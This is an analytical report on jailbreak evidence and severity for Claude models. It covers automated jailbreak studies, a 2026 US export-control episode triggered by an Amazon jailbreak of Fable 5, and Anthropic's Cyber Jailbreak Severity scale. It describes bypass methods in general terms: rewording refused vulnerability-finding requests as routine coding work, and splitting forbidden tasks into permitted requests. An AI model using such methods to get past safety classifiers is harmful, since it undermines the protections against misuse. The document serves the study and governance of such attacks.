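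The totals in the first row aren't comparable, because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four types of attack. The other rows cover those two types, with 15,652 attempts on each model. Fable 5 does best however many judges have to agree. Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does worst if more are required.

Fable 5 also left far more attempts unanswered. Among the attempts that got an answer, the attack that adapts to the model's replies succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes mostly from refusing more often. But an unanswered attempt doesn't help the attacker, so the success rate over all attempts matters more for a claim about safeguards. The unanswered attempts may include some that Anthropic's classifiers blocked.

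Only six of Fable 5's 620 harmful answers were about cybersecurity, compared with 289 of Opus 4.8's 1,315. In the two attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5 gave four harmful answers in about 1,450 cybersecurity attempts. The study shows that an automated attacker can get hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5, but it also gives some support to Anthropic's reply to Pliny, because Fable 5 mostly failed on subjects such as misinformation, where Anthropic hadn't claimed its strongest protection. The study can't show whether the classifiers or better refusal training explain why Fable 5 gave so few harmful cybersecurity answers. Franco says the study doesn't model production protections such as output filters and monitoring, and none of its ten categories isolates biological weapons.

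The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less reliable because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole gap because the gap disappears for the adaptive attack once unanswered attempts are excluded. But the paper's results give 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The gap is much larger for the other attack, at 0.7% and 9.5%, so Fable 5.1 is probably weaker there, but nobody has rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker to confirm it.

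People have not audited the judges' verdicts on a large scale either. Franco read a small sample and found that roughly a fifth of the confirmed answers began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then supplied the harmful content anyway. Franco warns against judging such answers by their openings. But the paper's published examples show only the openings, because Franco sensibly withheld the dangerous parts, so readers can't check the verdicts and must rely on the judges, much as Pliny's readers relied on Pliny.

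### What critics and developers owe each other

A critic should identify the exact model and version, the date, and the service or API used. Those details would have made it easy to check Anthropic's claim that some of Pliny's outputs came from another model. The record should also include the whole conversation, the settings and the failed attempts. It needn't be public, but someone other than the critic should see it, repeat the attack from a different account on requests the critic didn't choose, and report how many tries worked.

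Developers often misread failed attempts to reproduce a jailbreak. If a developer tries a reported jailbreak five times and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. After ten failures, it could still be as high as 26%. The developer may also have updated its classifiers since the report, in which case the failures don't show whether the jailbreak worked before. "We couldn't reproduce it" is therefore a weak reply unless the developer also gives the number of tries and the version tested.

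A critic who claims that an answer is dangerous should have experts check it. In *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 2026), the BBC asked licensed explosives experts to assess instructions it had obtained by jailbreaking the two chatbots, and the experts found that the instructions worked. This is much stronger evidence than a screenshot, because a chatbot can confidently give bomb-making instructions that don't work. It still doesn't establish uplift, which would require comparing people who use the chatbot with people who have only internet search, as Anthropic's 2025 virus-planning trial did.

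In return, a developer should let others check its account. It could give the critic logs of the critic's own attempts that show which model answered and whether a classifier intervened. This would not compromise other users' privacy. If the developer fears that the logs would teach attackers how to evade its classifiers, it can show them to an independent tester instead. It should also keep the affected version available to that tester, because a quick fix would otherwise destroy the evidence.

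The developer should say whether it reproduced the jailbreak, whether the model's answers were in a category it had promised to protect, and what it changed. It should also define "resolved", for example as "blocked on these models as of this date, and we will retest on each new release". A developer that receives thousands of reports can't reply carefully to each, but it can to those that include a full record and an independent repetition. This would also give critics a reason to supply both.

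### Publishing a method that still works

Publishing the method is the easiest way to let everyone check a jailbreak, but it also makes the jailbreak available for misuse. This risk is greatest when the jailbreak is universal, gives serious help and has no fix. The critic should then withhold the method and let an independent party confirm the result. This weakens the critic's case very little, because one credible confirmation is more convincing than many screenshots.

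This arrangement doesn't require a large institution. Willison describes how Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, assessed the unpublished report of a different Fable 5 jailbreak, the one that led to the US order. Readers can disagree with her, but she gave them a second opinion on evidence they couldn't see.

Secrecy should have an end date, though, because a developer that controls when a critic may publish has less reason to hurry. The low-severity Claude jailbreak in 0DIN's records reached the developer in August 2025 and the public 357 days later. The record lists the affected models, the severity, both dates and the finder, which is enough for an outsider to hold the developer to account. But after a year, the developer may have withdrawn the affected models, in which case readers can no longer repeat the attack on them. A shorter delay would be better for a minor weakness, while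 a dangerous weakness that the developer can't fix may justify a longer delay.

Withholding a jailbreak method is hardest to justify when the developer says that the jailbreak gives only harmless public information and leaves the important safeguards intact. Anthropic said this about Pliny's screenshots. Publishing the method would have done little harm if Anthropic was right, and would have let others test whether the classifiers still worked. If the method was too dangerous to publish, perhaps because someone could combine it with an attack on the classifiers, Anthropic left the most important part of the risk out of its reply.

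## The 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline over one jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon wrote the unpublished report that Katie Moussouris reviewed. The report led the US Commerce Department to put export controls on Fable 5 three days after the model's release. Most of what the researchers got the model to do was find flaws in code, a use that Anthropic openly allowed in the next version.

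### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software.

By Thursday, the Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did, but stressed that the hacking abilities of all leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White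 House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

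Even if officials gave few details, Anthropic seems to have known which report had alarmed them, because it argued with them that day about how simple Amazon's technique was. It failed to persuade them, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before anyone abroad or any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

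Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a set of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

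### Why the order covered Mythos 5

The jailbreak is a poor explanation for the controls on Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 matters because it might give the public abilities that Anthropic reserves for selected partners. Those partners already had the abilities, so Amazon's finding gave officials almost no new information about the risk of letting the partners use Mythos 5.

Officials had other reasons to worry about Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the government had approved 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

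The way the government relaxed the order also suggests that it cared about who had access. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, for users the government trusted, while the one with more safeguards stayed offline. This makes sense if officials thought vetting users was more reliable than using classifiers. The jailbreak therefore probably triggered the order but was only part of the reason for it, so the episode is weaker evidence than it seems of how officials would treat a jailbreak if they had no other concerns about the model.

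### What Amazon's researchers got the model to do

Anthropic wrote that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, gave more detail in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got it to deal with the flaws with the kind of request programmers make every day, and turned its output into test scripts in several manual steps.

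The accounts differ most on the exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledged the exploit code on June 30. Moussouris described scripts for testing whether a repair works, but she also told the Washington Examiner that such scripts could be turned into "proof of concept code", which shows a flaw is real by triggering it (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Defenders routinely write such code, but attackers can also build on it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that they centered on proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). Anthropic's first statement therefore omitted what seems to have worried Amazon most.

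Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If this is right, the researchers' results gave an attacker no uplift, because the attacker could have used one of the other models.

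The comparison shows less about the technique itself. Eight models can handle these flaws, so trying the technique on them can't show whether it gives access to Fable 5's greater abilities. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is true of the results it described. Someone would have to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't to learn whether it could expose such capabilities. Anthropic may have done this during its two weeks of work with the government, but it published no such result.

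### Moussouris's review and who had read the report

Moussouris judged the behavior "not a guardrail bypass" and the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at all three. She found the jailbreak easy, according to Fortune (2026), but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

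In the ordinary sense, though, the researchers did bypass a safeguard. Fable 5 refused their direct request to look for flaws, but dealt with the flaws when they asked differently. Anthropic called the technique a "bypass" that got the model to do one of the borderline tasks it blocks out of caution. Moussouris's argument is stronger as a claim about harm, because the researchers obtained ordinary defensive work.

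Anthropic gave Moussouris the report privately and asked for her opinion, so she was a reviewer chosen by one side. Her opinion is still hard to dismiss, because she helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She also criticized Anthropic's later repair, so she was not merely repeating the company's position.

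Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, but while signatures were still being gathered, she wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their signatures are good evidence that defenders value this kind of help, but very weak evidence about what Amazon found. The letter's organizer, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, had at least spoken with technical staff involved, and he told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

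Amazon could have settled some of this by publishing a redacted version of the report. Instead it declined to confirm that it had tested the model, saying it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

### The government's case

Officials had good reasons to take Amazon's warning seriously. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a false alarm, and as one of the first Glasswing partners it knew what Mythos models could do. This made it a credible source on whether the jailbreak worked, but an investor's willingness to report a jailbreak is weaker evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak is.

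The safeguards were also the main barrier between the public and the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic had withheld its first Mythos model from the public in April, saying it would wait for safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and two months later it said it had them. An official who believed Anthropic's account of the danger had reason to be alarmed by any sign that these safeguards were failing.

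Officials also had little time. Flaws in software can be exploited on the day that someone finds them, so waiting a month, as the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case was allowed to do, could have been far too slow. Suppose that a week offline costs $200 million, and that leaving a serious jailbreak open for that week would do $10 billion of damage. A one-week pause is then worth its cost if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above

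$200 million / $10 billion = 2%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how an official could think the jailbreak was probably minor and still reasonably want a pause.

The same calculation makes an 18-day order harder to defend. Officials could have quickly checked Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws by giving the same code to GPT-5.5. If they confirmed the claim, the chance that the jailbreak was serious should have dropped sharply. Some chance would have remained until they tested the technique on harder flaws, but those tests should have taken only days.

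Before Amazon's report, officials also had public evidence of more serious jailbreaks from the UK AISI results that Anthropic published with the model. Anyone who read those results should have expected a jailbreak like Amazon's. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected. Either officials had accepted the risk of such jailbreaks and then changed their minds, or they hadn't taken the published results into account.

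### Would the same standard halt every new model?

Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be cause for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

If one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, the argument is right, because no leading model would stay online for long. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, before it tested Fable 5, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and narrow ones are easier to find.

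One of the administration's two possible replies was that the standard would spare weaker models. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. But other developers were expected to reach that level within months, so the standard would soon apply to the newest models, which are the ones Anthropic was talking about.

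Sacks's account suggests a more workable standard, under which a developer loses its model only if it will neither fix a jailbreak nor pause access. Other developers could meet this standard, and it wouldn't require unbreakable safeguards. It would still need a reasonable deadline and a severity test. With a 90-minute deadline and no severity test, developers would have to take a model offline whenever a credible company reported any jailbreak, because they couldn't investigate and repair it in time. Herrera and Nolan also cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer could have provided.

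### Which claim did the order treat as refuted?

Lutnick didn't name a claim in his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, although he relied on a regulation about such uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the regulation lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military-intelligence services. The law firm doubts that the department's powers cover remote use of a model, which the department had not previously treated as an export.

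Under that legal test, the government only had to judge the risk unacceptable, not refute anything Anthropic had said. A jailbreak could be one piece of evidence for that judgment. In public, however, officials treated the jailbreak as proof that the safeguards had failed. Whether it contradicted Anthropic depends on what the company had claimed.

| Possible claim | Had Anthropic made it? | Effect of the Amazon report |
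|---|---|---|
| Nobody can jailbreak Fable 5 | No, it said the opposite at launch | Refuted |
| Fable 5 won't help anyone find flaws in code | Not in so many words | Refuted |
| Testers have found no universal jailbreak | Yes | Not contradicted by the published descriptions |
| The risk is comparable to that of models already available | Yes, on the day of the order | Not contradicted, but the flaws were too easy to test it |
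| The safeguards are robust enough for general release | Yes, without a numerical threshold | Weakened slightly |

The report clearly refuted only claims that Anthropic hadn't explicitly made. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. That would contradict the claim about universal jailbreaks. But Axios reported only that the other companies had called officials, and Moussouris and Anthropic both described something much narrower. I would need to see the other companies' evidence before giving the Fox account much weight.

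Anthropic deserves some blame for the confusion over finding flaws. In its launch announcement, it wrote that Mythos-class models excel at "discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that it had designed the classifiers to cover exploitation and "offensive cyber tasks in a broader sense". It didn't say that it would let Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models could also find. Fable 5 had also refused the researchers' direct request. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the safeguards were meant to stop Fable 5 from finding any vulnerabilities, and that Amazon had defeated them.

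The claim about general release mattered most for policy and is the hardest to test. A narrow jailbreak doesn't show that the model is too dangerous to release, but it can weaken the argument for release if it shows that the developer's tests missed something important. The Amazon report showed that the classifiers let through an ordinary request that led to work they would have blocked if it had been described differently. How much this matters depends on whether the same approach also works for dangerous requests, and the easy flaws in Amazon's report weren't enough to establish that.

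### A demonstration answered with a rate

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The government had acted on a single demonstration, but it accepted a repair whose effectiveness Anthropic reported as a rate. If one success had been enough to make the model unacceptable, a classifier that sometimes lets the technique through would not have solved the problem. By lifting the controls, officials accepted that some attempts could succeed, at least when the answers were harmless. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which referred to an evaluation of the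 "diversion risks now presented" by the models. This wording suggests that the department's estimate of the risk had changed, although it published neither the estimate nor the level of risk it would accept.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of tests behind its figure either. If it ran independent tests and the classifier blocked every attempt, it would need 299 of them to show, with 95% confidence, that the technique gets through less than 1% of the time, because

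0.99²⁹⁹ < 0.05.

If one attempt got through, the developer would need 473 tests. It could easily automate that many, but it would have to vary the code and the wording as much as real users do. Hundreds of near-copies of Amazon's prompt would show only that the classifier recognizes that prompt.

The 99% figure is also weak evidence of how hard new jailbreaks are to find. It measures how well Anthropic repaired one weakness, and blocking one jailbreak may leave others to find, as with OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6.

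Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behavior would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic partly confirmed this, writing that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the organizations that most need help would suffer, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5.

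Her objection is strongest if attackers and defenders send the same requests. Suppose one in 1,000 of these requests comes from an attacker and the classifier can't tell which. If it blocks 99% of 100,000 requests, it stops 99 from attackers and 98,901 from everyone else. A real classifier can do better by using the rest of the conversation. Outsiders can see how well the new one works against one technique, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless requests it blocks.

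The repair may have done very little to stop attackers from finding the flaws in Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic's own tests had shown could find the same flaws, so an attacker still gets the answer unless Opus 4.8's safeguards intervene. The repair helps only where Fable 5 can do more than Opus 4.8. It therefore makes sense as a precaution against someone using the technique on harder flaws, but Anthropic had said the report did not demonstrate that danger.

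### What the US testing center thought

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the Commerce Department that tests leading AI models. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed.

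But this is Anthropic's description of their view. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that, days after a June 2 presidential order on AI, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. So Anthropic, which was under pressure to reassure customers, was quoting a government body that may not have been free to publish its own account. CAISI's researchers may well hold this view, since Anthropic would have risked a great deal by inventing it while the Commerce Department could still reimpose controls. Still, outsiders can't see which attacks CAISI tried, how long it spent, or what reservations it had.

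In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, gave Congress a different impression of the government's evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the department's home for such assessments. He also said other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to.

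Kessler's statement and Anthropic's could both be true. CAISI could have considered the model dangerous to distribute and its safeguards very strong, and could have tested the safeguards only after the order. But if CAISI tested them before the order and found them extraordinarily strong, the department overruled or ignored its own testers. The department could show which happened by publishing a dated summary of CAISI's findings, without describing any attack.

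### Fable 5.1 and the new line

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published what its classifiers were meant to block: exploit development and "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which meant finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It classed finding easier flaws as low-risk, though it still blocked much of this work as part of the safety margin, and classed fixing simple or already known flaws as benign. By these categories, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was low-risk or benign, but the exploit demonstration was closer to the work Anthropic wanted to block.

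On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and changed which security tasks it blocks. The new model can look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write, for any user. Anthropic still blocks exploit development and the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which people usually receive software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Anthropic says its policy now permits inputs that demonstrate a flaw if they aren't a working exploit.

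Eleven weeks after the order, Anthropic allowed everyone to do most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak for. This supports its June statement that the behavior was inside the safety margin, and suggests that the company never considered finding ordinary flaws to be the danger. The government may still have been right to worry, since Anthropic made the decision and may have misjudged the risk.

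Anthropic's test results give some support to the new line. In a test on widely used open-source software, the September model found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Claude Opus 5, a weaker model that Anthropic had released in between, found one in 79.4%. When turning known Firefox flaws into exploits, the September model succeeded in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%. Blocking the September model from finding flaws like those in the first test would therefore keep very little from attackers, but blocking it from writing exploits could keep a lot from them. The first test may not include the rare, difficult flaws that Anthropic had called high-uplift in July, so it is weaker evidence that letting the model look for those is safe.

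The new policy also makes the safeguards look more accurate. Some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Part of any such drop comes from allowing requests that Anthropic used to block, which reduces interventions even if the classifier gets no better at telling attackers from defenders.

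Changing what the policy permits also changed what counts as a jailbreak. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic rejected one because the model had only identified and patched a vulnerability, which the policy permits. A similar result had helped take Fable 5 offline in June.

In the other ten sessions, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each allowed. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but a less capable model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results alone. If that is right, the testers gained little from Fable 5.1, but if it is wrong, permitted requests can add up to forbidden help, and checking each request against the policy can't rule out uplift. Running the same four tasks with only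 the less capable model would show whether Anthropic is right, but it reported no such test.

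## Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and US officials had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon report was. When the government lifted its controls on June 30, 2026, Anthropic divided jailbreaks into three kinds and outlined a way to score them. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels. The categories and the scale are both meant to separate whether a request got past a safeguard from whether the user gained anything dangerous.

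### The safety margin

For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intends to block all "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, and all "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which professionals also do in authorized tests. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large fraction of them. It doesn't intend to block benign requests, such as debugging, but expects its classifiers to block some. The blocked low-risk and benign requests make up most of the safety margin.

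The margin makes dangerous requests harder to disguise. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and a request for a working exploit scores 90. A jailbreak disguises requests so that their scores fall by 25 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, the disguised exploit request scores 65 and gets through. If the developer adds a margin by blocking everything above 30, the classifier blocks that request too. A request to check some code for flaws, which normally scores 50, falls to 25 and gets through even with the margin. The jailbreak still works, but it only gets the user help that the developer would have preferred to allow anyway.

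Anthropic reasoned this way about the Amazon report, accepting that a block had failed but denying that the safeguard had.

This reasoning assumes that the disguise works about equally well on every request. A different disguise might make an exploit request look like routine bug fixing and cut its score from 90 to 20. One success on a borderline request can't show which kind of disguise someone has found. A developer that says a jailbreak stayed inside the margin should therefore try the same technique on requests it considers dangerous and report how often the technique failed.

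The developer also needs to have defined the margin in advance, or it could later claim that any embarrassing jailbreak fell within it. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards to catch some harmless requests, but it published the four categories only after the dispute. Those categories should make later arguments about the margin easier to settle, although Anthropic says the classifiers might change in response to feedback.

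### Minor, narrow harmful and universal

Anthropic divides jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful, and universal ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests inside the safety margin or, at worst, ones that may or may not be harmful, but not the clearly dangerous behaviors that the safeguards exist to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of them. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most concerning. It considers narrow harmful ones typically low to moderate in severity, because they are of limited use to an attacker.

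Each label combines breadth with danger, so some cases fit badly. A method that unlocked the whole margin and nothing else would count as minor despite its breadth. A method that unlocked five dangerous tasks out of twenty would be neither narrow nor universal. A narrow jailbreak could also be worse than a broad one if the one answer it produced were, for example, a way to break into software that most banks use.

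Anthropic wrote on June 30 that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were all minor. This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's results before launch. The institute's testers got the model to give answers about exploiting vulnerabilities, and it sometimes completed several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic puts exploitation in its high-risk category. It may have meant only jailbreaks that people reported after the launch, or it may have judged that the answers the institute got gave no dangerous help, but it didn't explain.

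### Four scores and a total

The CJS scale replaces the three labels with scores on four axes. Two axes describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Help that existing tools also give | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
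| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many distinct offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

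Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. It concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain is lower when only an expert could tell the good output from the bad, because the attacker still has to judge the output.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks. It gives CJS-0 to a harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases,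 because ordinary tutorials contain it.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the level that the total gives, but may never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when, for example, a single output is severe enough to need a response on its own, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to make the risk materially worse.

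Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by some factor k. With scores g, b, e and d on the four axes, the danger is then proportional to

kᵍ × kᵇ × kᵉ × kᵈ = kᵍ⁺ᵇ⁺ᵉ⁺ᵈ.

The scale needs a special rule for zero capability gain, because a score of zero multiplies the danger by k⁰, which is 1. Without the rule, a useless but widely known jailbreak could get a high rating. Breadth needs no such rule, because a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability can still do damage.

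Discoverability is the axis most likely to mislead a developer that uses the score to decide how urgent a fix is. A universal jailbreak scores zero on it while a trusted reporter keeps the method secret, and gets the full score on the day someone posts the method online. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk starts to rise that day, so a developer that waited for the higher score would have lost time it could have used to fix the jailbreak. The developer also can't know whether a criminal has already found the same method. A low discoverability score is therefore a good reason to be calm about the coming week, but not to postpone the repair.

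### How adding scores can hide a dangerous extreme

Because the scale adds the scores for each axis, high scores on some axes can offset a low score on another. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. One jailbreak took experts months to find and works on only one vulnerability, but that vulnerability would let an attacker into hospitals around the world. It scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, a total of 5. A second jailbreak is a public prompt that gives slightly better help than existing tools on many tasks. It scores 1, 3, 4 and 4 on the same axes, a total of 12. If each point doubles the danger, the scale rates the public prompt as 2⁷, or 128, times as dangerous as the first jailbreak.

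That ranking may be right for everyday crime, since thousands of people could use the public prompt, but it is probably wrong if one attacker could kill people by exploiting the hospital vulnerability.

Anthropic's reply is that assessors may raise a level. One of its examples closely fits this case: a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. But assessors don't have to raise the level, and the developer may be the one assessing. A fixed rule that rates any jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 as at least high (CJS-3) would rely less on the developer's judgment. It would also cause some false alarms about jailbreaks that hardly anyone could find or use, but that seems acceptable for findings this serious.

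Publishing the four scores along with the level would also help. Readers who see "4, 0, 1, 0" know to ask what the one vulnerability was, but they wouldn't know to ask if they saw only "CJS-1" or "CJS-2".

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses three hypothetical jailbreaks to show how existing tools affect severity. All three find Log4Shell, a real and critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a component that a huge number of programs use to record events. In two of the examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool could, and Anthropic rates these as more severe. In the third, a jailbroken present-day model finds it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

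The model does the same thing in all three versions, and only the harm differs. If its developer had claimed that the model would never find such a flaw for anyone, each version would refute the claim equally. A CJS level therefore can't show whether a safeguard worked. A developer that responds to a reported jailbreak with "it was only CJS-0" is answering a different question, about severity, although that question is often more important.

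The falling score is reasonable for someone deciding what to fix first, but a jailbreak's output can become harmless while the technique remains dangerous. A technique that found Log4Shell in 2021 might find a different unknown flaw today. Assessors who rated only the original output again would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. They should try the technique on a task that current tools can't do, and score that result.

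### Scoring the Amazon report

On the facts Anthropic has published, the Amazon report scores CJS-0. Weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in it, so the capability gain is zero and the other three axes don't affect the score.

The result depends heavily on the zero for capability gain. Suppose an assessor thought that Fable 5 had saved attackers a little time and gave it a 1 instead. The researchers had worked with several flaws, so breadth might also be 1. They needed some manual steps to get test scripts, but the prompts were simple, so ease might be 2. Amazon hadn't published the method, but programmers make that kind of request every day, so discoverability might be 3. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, the total would be 7 out of 16. One more point for capability gain would therefore move the report from the bottom of the scale to nearly the middle.

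Amazon's choice of test material also made a low score almost inevitable. Testing a jailbreak on known and planted flaws is responsible because it gives nobody a new way to attack software, but other tools can usually find such flaws too. A careful tester will therefore often get CJS-0 for a technique that would score much higher if someone reckless tried it on important software. If Amazon's technique turned out to work on harder flaws, the report would deserve a much higher level, even though the original evidence was the same.

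### The CNAS alternative

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on June 26, four days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria. "Universality" is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or many across several fields. "Depth" is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out as an agent. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the resulting help is, including whether people could get it elsewhere. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

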